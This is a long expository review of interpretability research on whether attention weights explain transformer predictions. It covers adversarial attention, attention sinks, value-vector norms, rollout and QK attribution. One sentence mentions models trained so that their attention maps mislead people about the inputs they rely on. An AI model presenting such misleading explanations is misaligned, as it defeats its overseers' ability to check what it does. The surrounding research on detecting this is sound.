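The results again depended heavily on how far information had spread between words before it reached the attention layer. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that let each word draw only on its near neighbours, decisions flipped much sooner. When they removed all mixing between words, decisions flipped sooner still, and attention did as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is far from a fail-safe indicator.

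### "An explanation", not "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019. They found the correlation experiments convincing, but they did not think that swapping the attention weights showed what Jain and Wallace said it did.

Their first objection is that a model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so the parts depend on one another. Jain and Wallace broke this dependence by writing in new weights by hand, separately for each text. They never produced a trained model that would attend to "was" in the hostile review. Ju and colleagues later made the point more strongly, in a passage that Bibal and colleagues quote, saying that a network with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

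How much this objection matters depends on the question. Overwriting the weights and leaving the rest of the model alone is the right way to test whether its verdict depended on its attention. Woodward does the same when he nails the barometer's dial in place. It doesn't matter that the model wouldn't produce those weights itself. The objection has more force against the claim that a different story about the model would have been equally good, because such a story has to hold for more than one review, and these weights were invented for one review at a time.

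Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention is meant to provide "an explanation; not the explanation". An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the model condenses 179 weights into one number, and very many lists of weights will produce the same number. The list the model used is not false or meaningless just because other lists would have produced the same result.

This objection depends on the difference between finding one other attention map that gives the same output and showing that the original map did not matter. The second claim is much stronger, because it means the output would have stayed the same whatever the model had attended to.

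Suppose a review has four hidden states that would score −4, −4, 4 and 4 on their own, and the model puts all its attention weight on the first. The probability that the review is positive is then 0.018. If all the weight moves to the second state, the probability is still 0.018, although the two attention maps don't overlap. If it moves to the third, the probability becomes 0.982. The prediction in this example depends entirely on where the model attends, but different maps can still produce the same prediction.

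Jain and Wallace's search would have found such a map both here and in the text whose states scored −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, where the choice of map barely affects the output, so the search can't distinguish the two cases. Shuffling can distinguish them, because about half of all shuffles would reverse the verdict on the four-state review and none would reverse it on the other text. Their shuffling results are therefore better evidence against attention narratives than the more striking pairs of heatmaps. However, they reported the median change in output over 100 shuffles, which can be close to zero even when a sizeable minority of shuffles change the verdict.

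Serrano and Smith's removals need to be read with the same care. If the model had split its weight between the first two states of the four-state review, zeroing either weight would have moved all the weight to the other, and the verdict would not have changed. So an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the removed state had no influence, because another state may have served as its backup.

Researchers still use Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) invokes it for a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and gives attention scores to the sentences of the case. The study also removes the sentences with the highest scores and checks whether the predictions change, which could show that a story about those sentences is wrong.

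### Four tests for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests of their own and ran them on recurrent models for six of Jain and Wallace's classification tasks. They scored the models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news stories about business or world affairs, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on posts about baseball or hockey. It fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote, and set the first two tasks aside. Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence had thus come from models in which attention barely improved performance. The same result also casts doubt on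 explanations based on heatmaps from such models.

The next test measured how much attention varies by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained each model eight times from different random starting points. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights stayed much the same. On diabetes summaries that the model classed as negative, they already differed a great deal between runs, so it was less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights there. This variation can also count against attention as an explanation, because if equally good models attend to different words depending on the random seed, a story read from any one of them partly reflects its seed.

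For the third test they trained an adversary, a complete model whose job was to copy the ordinary model's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text it minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the ordinary model, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. The first term penalises a difference in predictions, the second rewards a difference in attention, and λ sets the balance between them. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this procedure had to find one set of parameters that worked for every text.

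It often succeeded. On IMDB reviews, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence (0.646) came with a drop in F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is fairly easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but that searching for separate weights for each text had made it look much easier than it is.

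In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model, froze them, and built them into a simple network that processed each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, this network should do well. The table shows its F1 scores with different sets of weights.

| Weights used in the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
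|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The weights from the ordinary model were better than those the simple network learned for itself, on all four tasks. The adversary's weights were usually poor, and on IMDB they were worse than no guidance at all: 0.700 against 0.863 for equal weights. (The adversary for the anemia task had stayed closer to the ordinary model's attention, which may be why its weights worked so well.)

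These figures are the best evidence for attention in the dispute. They show that ordinary training leads a model to put weight on words that are useful for the task, rather than on arbitrary ones. But they don't show that the recurrent model's predictions depended on those words. On IMDB, the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, while the adversary itself scored 0.905 with them. Presumably the adversary's recurrent part had carried the evidence from the informative words to the positions it attended to. An ordinary model could do some of this too, and the guide test would not detect it, because the test replaces the recurrent part.

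### What the two sides came to agree on

The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that some people would be satisfied with one sufficient explanation among several. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that misleading maps exist for some tasks, and thought this should make researchers hesitate to look to attention for one true account of how a model linked its input to its output.

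The organisers of a 2023 workshop asked researchers who had disagreed in print to reflect on their work together, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They agreed that attention in recurrent networks can explain a prediction faithfully under certain conditions, and that whether it does depends on the dataset and the model. Their slides also recall a blog post in which Jain accepted both of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections but qualified each with a question. The first was why papers print heatmaps of a handful of examples if attention means nothing apart from the whole model. The second was whether attention shows which cause the model used when several could have produced the prediction. None of the four tests answers this second question, which an attention narrative is supposed to answer.

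Bibal and colleagues report that the kind of task also matters. Vashishth and colleagues found that when a model classifies a single text, its attention layer acts much like a gate, and the learned weights are not really attention in the usual sense. When the model has to relate two texts or generate a new one, as in translation, altering the weights makes it perform significantly worse. Jain and Wallace's results for question answering, where a model relates a question to a passage, only partly fit this pattern. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that shuffling the weights affected the model's outputs on questions about CNN articles. But the average correlation between attention and gradients on those questions was only 0.20, lower than on most of the single-text tasks.

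Researchers have also trained models whose attention maps mislead people about what the models rely on, so a model may be using inputs it shouldn't even when its map looks fine.

Grimsley et al. (2020) go further than any of the 2019 papers. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they argue that attention layers cannot provide causal explanations at all. According to Bibal and colleagues, this is because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. That is right about weights considered alone, since a weight only multiplies whatever the attended position holds. But a cause can depend on other conditions, as striking a match causes a flame only if there is oxygen. In the diabetes summaries, moving the attention while everything else stayed fixed changed the prediction, which is ordinary evidence of a cause.

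### Changing the attention in a language model

Such experiments are harder to run on a transformer, which has no single list of weights to overwrite. If an experimenter changes the attention in an early layer, all the later layers receive different vectors, so their attention may change too. Jain and Wiegreffe think attention in transformers is no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* presents the 2019 findings as one reason researchers later shifted from looking at heads to intervening on them.

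Some studies of language models still only compare attention with behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of text into a model's context and measured how much attention each received in the last full-attention layer. The text that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only text that did have an effect received less. Attention seemed to follow how surprising the wording was. This is a reason not to infer influence from a heatmap, but the sample was small (36 matched cases) and the study did not set attention directly. The texts differed in wording, which could have affected attention and behaviour separately.

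Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did change the attention. They asked whether function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, act as anchors that help a model retain information from earlier text. One of their experiments gave this idea some support. At a distance of 80 tokens, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability that GPT-2 gave to the right word by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. If function words help because models attend to them, more attention to them should help more.

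Dangal and Shakya therefore added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function word before the softmax, in every head of every layer. They then checked that attention to function words had increased. With the largest constant, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

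The models made little use of it. Neither GPT-2 nor the smaller Llama model improved significantly at any distance after Dangal and Shakya corrected for the number of comparisons. A Llama model with three billion parameters got worse by up to 5.03 percentage points on their measure. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.53 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero.

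These are small models by current standards, and the evidence is thin for some of them. Dangal and Shakya ran the Llama models with only two random seeds each and call the harm to the larger one preliminary. They tested the models on English Wikipedia text of at most 512 tokens. More seriously, they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The lack of benefit matters most to their argument at 40 to 90 tokens, but the extra attention may have gone to other positions there, in which case the result would be weak evidence.

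A null result here would also be hard to interpret. A head that attends more to function words must attend less to everything else, and the gain from one could cancel the loss from the other. Applying the same change to every head might help some heads and disrupt others. And even if a model does no better with more attention to commas, it might still do much worse with less.

In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya gave models four facts about people with invented names and checked whether the right name outranked the other three. With 80 tokens between fact and question, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. Average attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in the Llama model at that distance, so the model that kept more of its attention did better. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless see the result as the opposite of what attention would predict.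 The results within each model fit their view better, because both models succeeded more often at longer distances, where average attention was lower. But they acknowledge that longer distances also put more text between the facts, which could have made the names easier to keep apart.

*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) describes a method that deliberately alters a language model's attention. It concludes from the same debate that showing a change in attention is "necessary but not sufficient" to show a change in what the model generates. The study therefore pairs each attention measurement with one taken with the method turned off, and compares the outputs separately.

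Dangal and Shakya draw a bolder conclusion, that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain and not through the attention they receive. This has some support, because an inserted comma adds a new position with its own hidden state, whereas their intervention only made the model draw more heavily on existing positions. But a comma's hidden state can affect a later word only if some head attends to the comma, since only attention moves information between positions. Their results better support the narrower claim that a model does not necessarily make better use of a word when its heads, on average, give that word more weight.

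## How much does an attention weight say about what a token contributes?

More attention to a word may not help a model because the attention weight is only one factor in what a head adds to the residual stream. The head multiplies each weight by a transformed value vector, W_O W_V xⱼ, from its OV circuit, and these vectors differ in length and direction. In the three-token example, the last position gave the tokens weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1, 3 and 1, their contributions have lengths of about 0.07, 0.73 and 0.09. The first token is the darkest in the heatmap but contributes the least, about one eleventh as much as the second.

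A token's contribution also depends on the direction of its vector. If the three vectors lie on one line and the third points the opposite way to the others, the third token shortens the output from 0.80 to 0.71. The map can't show this, because attention weights are never negative.

### Length and direction in real models

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, ‖aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ‖, instead of by the weight aᵢⱼ alone. They compared the two measures in BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had noticed that many heads give this token very large weights, and guessed that a head does this when the text contains nothing for it to collect.

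The lengths support that guess. The separator's transformed vectors were so short that it contributed little despite its large weights. The more weight a head gave it, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter. The rarer a word was, the longer its vector tended to be (a correlation of 0.75), but its average attention weight hardly varied with its frequency (0.06), so the heatmaps don't show this effect.

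Kobayashi and colleagues applied the same measure to a German–English transformer. They matched words to their translations more accurately using the lengths than using the attention weights, so part of attention's poor record on this task came from ignoring the value vectors.

BERT dates from 2018. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied four newer language models with seven or eight billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Their measure includes direction:

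cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

Here ṽⱼ is the transformed value vector and oᵢ is the attention output at position *i*. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions to an output sum to 1, but individual contributions can be negative. In the example of three vectors on a line, the third token's contribution is −0.13.

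To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each text, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If the ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should harm the predictions a lot and zeroing the bottom ones very little. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking in all four models. Multiplying the weights by length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it most. The test somewhat favours their measure, because it removes the value vectors, which raw weights leave out.

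They also calculated how much of the variation in contributions each factor accounts for in Llama 3.1. The first token of a text behaved very differently from the rest.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 8% | 45% |
| Weight and length | 16% | 58% |
| Weight and direction | 61% | 83% |
| Length and direction, without the weight | 73% | 2% |

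The attention weight is the best single guide to how much an ordinary token contributes, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained and is almost useless for the first token. These figures cover only what a token adds to the output of one attention layer.

### The weight on the first token

The first token is a large exception, because it receives much of the attention in current language models. Researchers call it an attention sink, a token that many positions give large weights even though it matters little to the meaning of the text. The first token is often a marker for the beginning of a text, identical in every prompt. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that gave it, on average, at least 0.8 of their weight. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 73% in the 70-billion model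 and 78% in the 405-billion model.

Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention changes with distance and found that it fell steadily, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens. In the smaller Llama model, attention at 100 tokens was 3.7 times as high as at five. The positions 100 tokens back happened to fall at the start of the text, so they had to discard that distance.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) offers an explanation for why the first token acts as an anchor. Positions in these models can't draw on later ones, so only the first token is available to all of them. Its own vector also never takes in anything from other tokens. But the paper adds that research on sinks is recent and "lacks definitive answers".

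Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing. A head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing to collect, and weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. They describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. So the dark column in this head's map means that the head adds almost nothing for most of the text.

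In their view, idle heads keep the vectors at different positions from blending into one another. They changed one word of a prompt in Gemma, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Almost no sinks formed in models trained on 128 tokens at a time, and many formed in those trained on longer texts, as their account predicts. When they removed the marker from a model trained only on texts that included it, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This result is less clear, because the unfamiliar input may have caused much of the increase.

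Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute that a sink is only a harmless place for spare attention weight. In Llama 3.1, the first token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens (a cosine of about −0.2), while other tokens' vectors pointed slightly towards one another (about 0.2). As Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled the first token's short value vectors down to zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse, which should not happen if those vectors did nothing.

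They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions of many tokens that each receive a little weight. If so, a head's output is smallest when the sink receives much, but not all, of the weight. Suppose the average of the other tokens' vectors has length 1, the sink's vector has length 0.5, and the cosine between them is −0.2. By their approximate formula, the output has length 0.5 if the sink receives all the weight, but only 0.41 if it receives 0.76. Raising the sink's weight further would make the output larger again.

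*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that sinks do something useful. Removing them completely made models worse, although weakening them moderately made models better.

In image models, two sinks that both appear as a dark stripe in the attention map can do different things. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish a sink that lets a head do nothing from one that broadcasts, meaning that it sends the same substantial vector to every position. They found both kinds in DINOv2, a large image model. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length that added nearly the same thing at every position.

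When Fesser and colleagues set the first kind of vector to zero, the model's final representation of the image barely changed, but giving these vectors an ordinary value disrupted it. Removing the second kind did affect the representation. It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, though *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions recent work on models that combine images and text in which the sink carries structured, global information that shapes the output.

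The size of a sink can depend on a quantity unrelated to the words in the prompt. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the first token received 0.89 of the attention in one layer of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Changing a single number in that token's vector from 8.8 to −7.5 or lower cut this to about 0.46. Sinks form differently in other models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds this dependence on a narrow channel in Llama but not in GPT-2 or Pythia, on a sample of only eight sequences. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) altered the pattern of variation among hidden states before a sink appeared. This weakened the later sink in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened it in OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

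### Attending to a word and lowering its score

A large weight on a word with a long value vector still doesn't show whether the head makes an answer more or less likely. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of the words it attends to. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model raise the logit of "love" because words in a text often repeat. The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

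They first used the head's OV circuit to calculate how attending to a given token would change every logit. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. Finally, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

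This head is one of the two that lower the correct name's score in the prompt about Mary and John. At the last position, its map has a large weight on "Mary", as do the maps of the heads that copy the name towards the output. The explanation "The model attends to 'Mary', then outputs 'Mary'" fits both maps equally well, even though the copying heads help produce that answer and this head makes it less likely.

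To tell whether the head raises or lowers the logit of "love", one has to compare the head's output with the direction that raises or lowers that logit. The measures of length and direction would not have shown this. When the head attends mainly to "love", the vector from "love" makes up most of the head's output, so it is long and points the same way as that output in either case. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but they have no detailed account of how it works in larger models.

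### What a position holds

An attention weight on "Mary" applies to the vector at that word's position. After the first layer, this vector may also hold information from other positions, though people usually read the weight as if it applied to the word alone. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each hidden state was to a small change in each input token, and expressing these sensitivities as shares of the total. After the first layer, the median share of the token at the same position was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

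The original word was still easy to recover. A simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the nearest input token in the sentence, identified the right word for 93% of hidden states in the last layer. The two results are compatible because the sentences averaged 58 tokens. An equal split would have given each token less than 2%, so 10.7% is enough to stand out. Labeling a position with its original word is therefore usually accurate, but it doesn't show that a head attending there uses the information about that word. A head might attend to a word like "a" because its position holds information about a country mentioned earlier.

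Every position in BERT can draw on the whole text, but positions in GPT-2 small can't draw on later ones, so it is easier to bound what has been mixed into each vector. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "Mary" is the second token, so its vector can hold nothing about John, the store or the drink. The second "John" is the tenth token, and its vector can hold information from all nine before it. Saying that a head attends to "Mary" is therefore a fairly safe description of what it reads. If a head attends to the second "John", it could be reading the name, the fact that the name is repeated, or something else from the first half of the sentence.

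### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that for long texts, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output from a head. Write A for the attention weights and T for the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, one for each token. The head's output is AT. If some change Ã to the weights satisfies ÃT = 0, then

(A + Ã)T = AT

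and neither the head nor anything after it is affected.

Such changes exist because a value vector is short. In BERT it has 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows of T can be independent. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some combination of rows must cancel out. The changes must also add up to zero, because attention weights always sum to one, and this uses up one more degree of freedom. No weight may become negative, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change always meets this condition. For a text of *n* tokens and value vectors of *d* numbers, there are at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent ways to change the weights without any effect.

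The three-token example shows this if the value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the output is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 = 1.42. Moving 0.20 of the second token's weight to the other two, half to each, gives 0.77 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.19 × 3, which is also 1.42. The output is the same even though the second token has lost most of its weight and the third has about twice as much as before. These alternative weights follow from the algebra alone, whereas finding the adversarial weights for the film review took a search procedure.

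As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts from the weights the part that cannot influence the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator token, which agrees with the lengths Kobayashi and colleagues measured. But effective attention can be negative, so it no longer shows how a head divides its weight. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version that avoids this. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) instead proposes building models with longer value vectors.

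The proof doesn't apply to short prompts such as the one about Mary. That prompt has 14 tokens, and GPT-2 small's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the transformed vectors can all be independent, in which case only one set of weights gives the head's output. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers, there are at least 871 independent ways to change the weights of every head without changing its output. Even then, the alternatives may be close to the original, especially if one token has nearly all the weight, because the other weights can hardly be reduced. As with the adversarial weights, an alternative with the same output doesn't show that attention is irrelevant. Given the proof, though, a difference between two heatmaps isn't always a difference in what the model did.

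### Adding up attention across layers

Abnar and Zuidema tried to repair attention maps by tracing weights back to the input. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), they introduced attention rollout, which treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. To find out how much of a token reaches a later layer, one multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the paths. Since a position also keeps its previous vector, rollout counts half of each new vector as coming from attention and half as carried over:

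A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here W is the attention map averaged over all heads in a layer, and I is the identity matrix, which connects every position to itself. Multiplying these matrices for successive layers gives the rollout. Suppose the last position gives "store" a weight of 0.8 in the second layer, and "store" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.5 in the first. The path from "Mary" through "store" then contributes 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10.

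Rollout did well on a small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the answer. In the top layer, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout hardly helped on a version of BERT trained to judge film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

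Rollout has most of the problems of the attention weights it multiplies. It ignores value vectors, so it counts a sink with a negligible value vector as a major source of information. Averaging the heads hides their differences, and a head that suppresses "Mary" adds to the total for "Mary" just as a head that copies it does. Rollout also assumes an equal split between old and new information, which nobody measured in the model. The result is the same whichever output one asks about, so it can't help explain why the model produced "Mary" and not "John". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposed drawing a separate map for each possible answer. It also criticised Abnar and Zuidema for comparing rollout only with raw attention, and for judging it only against measures of relevance taken from the same model.

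Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in models where tokens can't attend to later ones, which include most current language models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The results concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

### What bypasses attention

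Even a perfect account of every attention head would leave out much of what a transformer does. The residual connection carries each position's vector forward regardless of what the heads do, and the attention map doesn't show this. The map's diagonal shows how much each position draws on itself through the head's OV circuit, which is a separate path. The map also leaves out the MLP layers.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured how much attention and the MLP layers each contributed to a signal in a language model's residual stream that separates questions about invented things from questions about real ones. The MLP layers contributed 5.66 times as much as attention. With attention switched off from layer 17 to layer 25, the model still answered 95% of the questions about real things correctly, down from 100%, and it declined to answer 75% of the questions about invented things,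 up from 60%. An attention narrative about those layers would have described steps that the answers hardly needed. But with attention switched off from layer 13 onwards, the model stopped producing coherent answers, so the later MLP layers still depended on what attention had brought to each position.

The same division appears in models that answer questions about images. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether attention maps could predict if an answer would be correct. Features such as how sharply the model focused on one part of the image explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness, even when the researchers selected the heads with the greatest direct effect on the output. The models still needed attention to answer at all.

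## Why did the head attend there?

Even if we know that a head attended to a word and raised its logit by copying it towards the output, we don't yet know why the head attended to that word rather than another. To explain that, we need to examine the head's QK circuit.

Researchers at Anthropic ran into this gap in their own explanations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model gets from one prompt to its next token. Most nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "the name Sally". Each edge measures how much one node contributed to another. To make the contributions add up exactly, the researchers froze the attention weights from the model's run on the prompt, as Elhage and colleagues had done in their thought experiment. The graph therefore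 shows what the heads carried between positions, but not why they attended to those positions.

One of the prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph had a direct edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit at the end. Kamath and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original graphs, later wrote that, on this account, the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", and that this is "not a useful explanation of the model's computation".

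The edge is better evidence than a heatmap, since it includes the OV circuit and extends to the output. But the hard part of the task is picking the right word, and the prompt has eleven others. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts like this, for which they call their graphs "essentially useless". Researchers still build graphs with frozen attention, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

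### Induction in two steps

Elhage and colleagues had already explained in 2021 how a head in a very small model finds "Sally". The mechanism, called induction, takes two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At the position of "Sally", it attends to the token just before and writes to the residual stream there that "Aunt" came before. In a later layer, an induction head computes its query at the second "Aunt" from the current token, and its key at "Sally" from what the previous-token head wrote. The two match, so "Sally" gets a high attention score. The induction head's OV circuit then copies "Sally" and raises its logit.

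So the induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it is "Aunt". Its map shows a link from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and the previous-token head's map shows a link from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". But the explanation depends on the induction head using what the previous-token head wrote, and neither map shows that.

Researchers often identify induction heads from their attention maps alone. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measures how much weight a head puts on the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. It counts the head as an induction head if that weight is at least 30 times what evenly spread attention would give and no other pattern on its list fits better. But on the Sally prompt, a head that attends to names in general would also attend to "Sally".

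### Splitting a score into pairs

Kamath and colleagues answer the question with a method they call QK attribution. It starts from the score that a head computes before the softmax. If x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends and x_k the residual stream at the position it might attend to, then, leaving out the division by √dₖ, the score is

(W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

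This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. So if each vector is a sum, we can multiply out the brackets, as in (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd.

Kamath and colleagues get these sums from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Write u_f for the features at the attending position and a_f for how active each one is, and write v_g and b_g for the same things at the other position. The score is then

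Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (u_fᵀ W_QK v_g) + remaining terms

where the remaining terms come from constant biases and from whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The bracket depends only on the head's weights and the feature directions, while a_f and b_g depend on the prompt.

In an invented example, a head has two active features on the query side at the second "Aunt" and two on the key side at "Sally".

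| Query-side feature (activation) | Key-side feature (activation) | Strength of the pair | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | "name of an aunt" (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Aunt" (2) | "first name" (2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "a name comes next" (1) | "name of an aunt" (3) | 0 | 0 |
| "a name comes next" (1) | "first name" (2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The score for "Sally" is 4.2. Suppose the text also contains "Peter" and "visiting". "Peter" has the "first name" feature but not the "name of an aunt" feature, so it scores 1.2, and "visiting" scores 0. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give "Sally" a weight of 0.94, "Peter" 0.05 and "visiting" 0.01. Without the "name of an aunt" feature, "Sally" would also score 1.2, and the weights would be 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13. The first row of the table therefore explains why the head attended more to "Sally" than to "Peter". The "first name"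 rows add the same 1.2 to both names, so they only help explain why the head attended more to either name than to "visiting".

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in an attribution graph, so they don't have to choose heads by looking for an attention map that suits the answer. A head's contribution depends on its attention weight and on how strongly its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. This would be very hard to calculate for features many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. They avoid this problem by using features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

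### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small set of heads carried the edge from "Sally" to the output. The feature pairs behind their attention scores suggested that the heads combined two heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" up and down, but only in the input to the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the information needed to say "Sally" remained available. When they removed the features, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The change could affect the output only through those heads' attention, so this is good evidence that the answer depended on where the heads attended, and that their attention depended on these features.

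The earlier step also looked more specific than the usual description of a previous-token head, which is supposed to attend one position back whatever the words are. Several heads linked the first "Aunt" to "Sally" and produced a feature that means "the last token was Aunt". Their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Kamath and colleagues describe no intervention on this step, so the only evidence is the attributions, which leave out the effect of word position.

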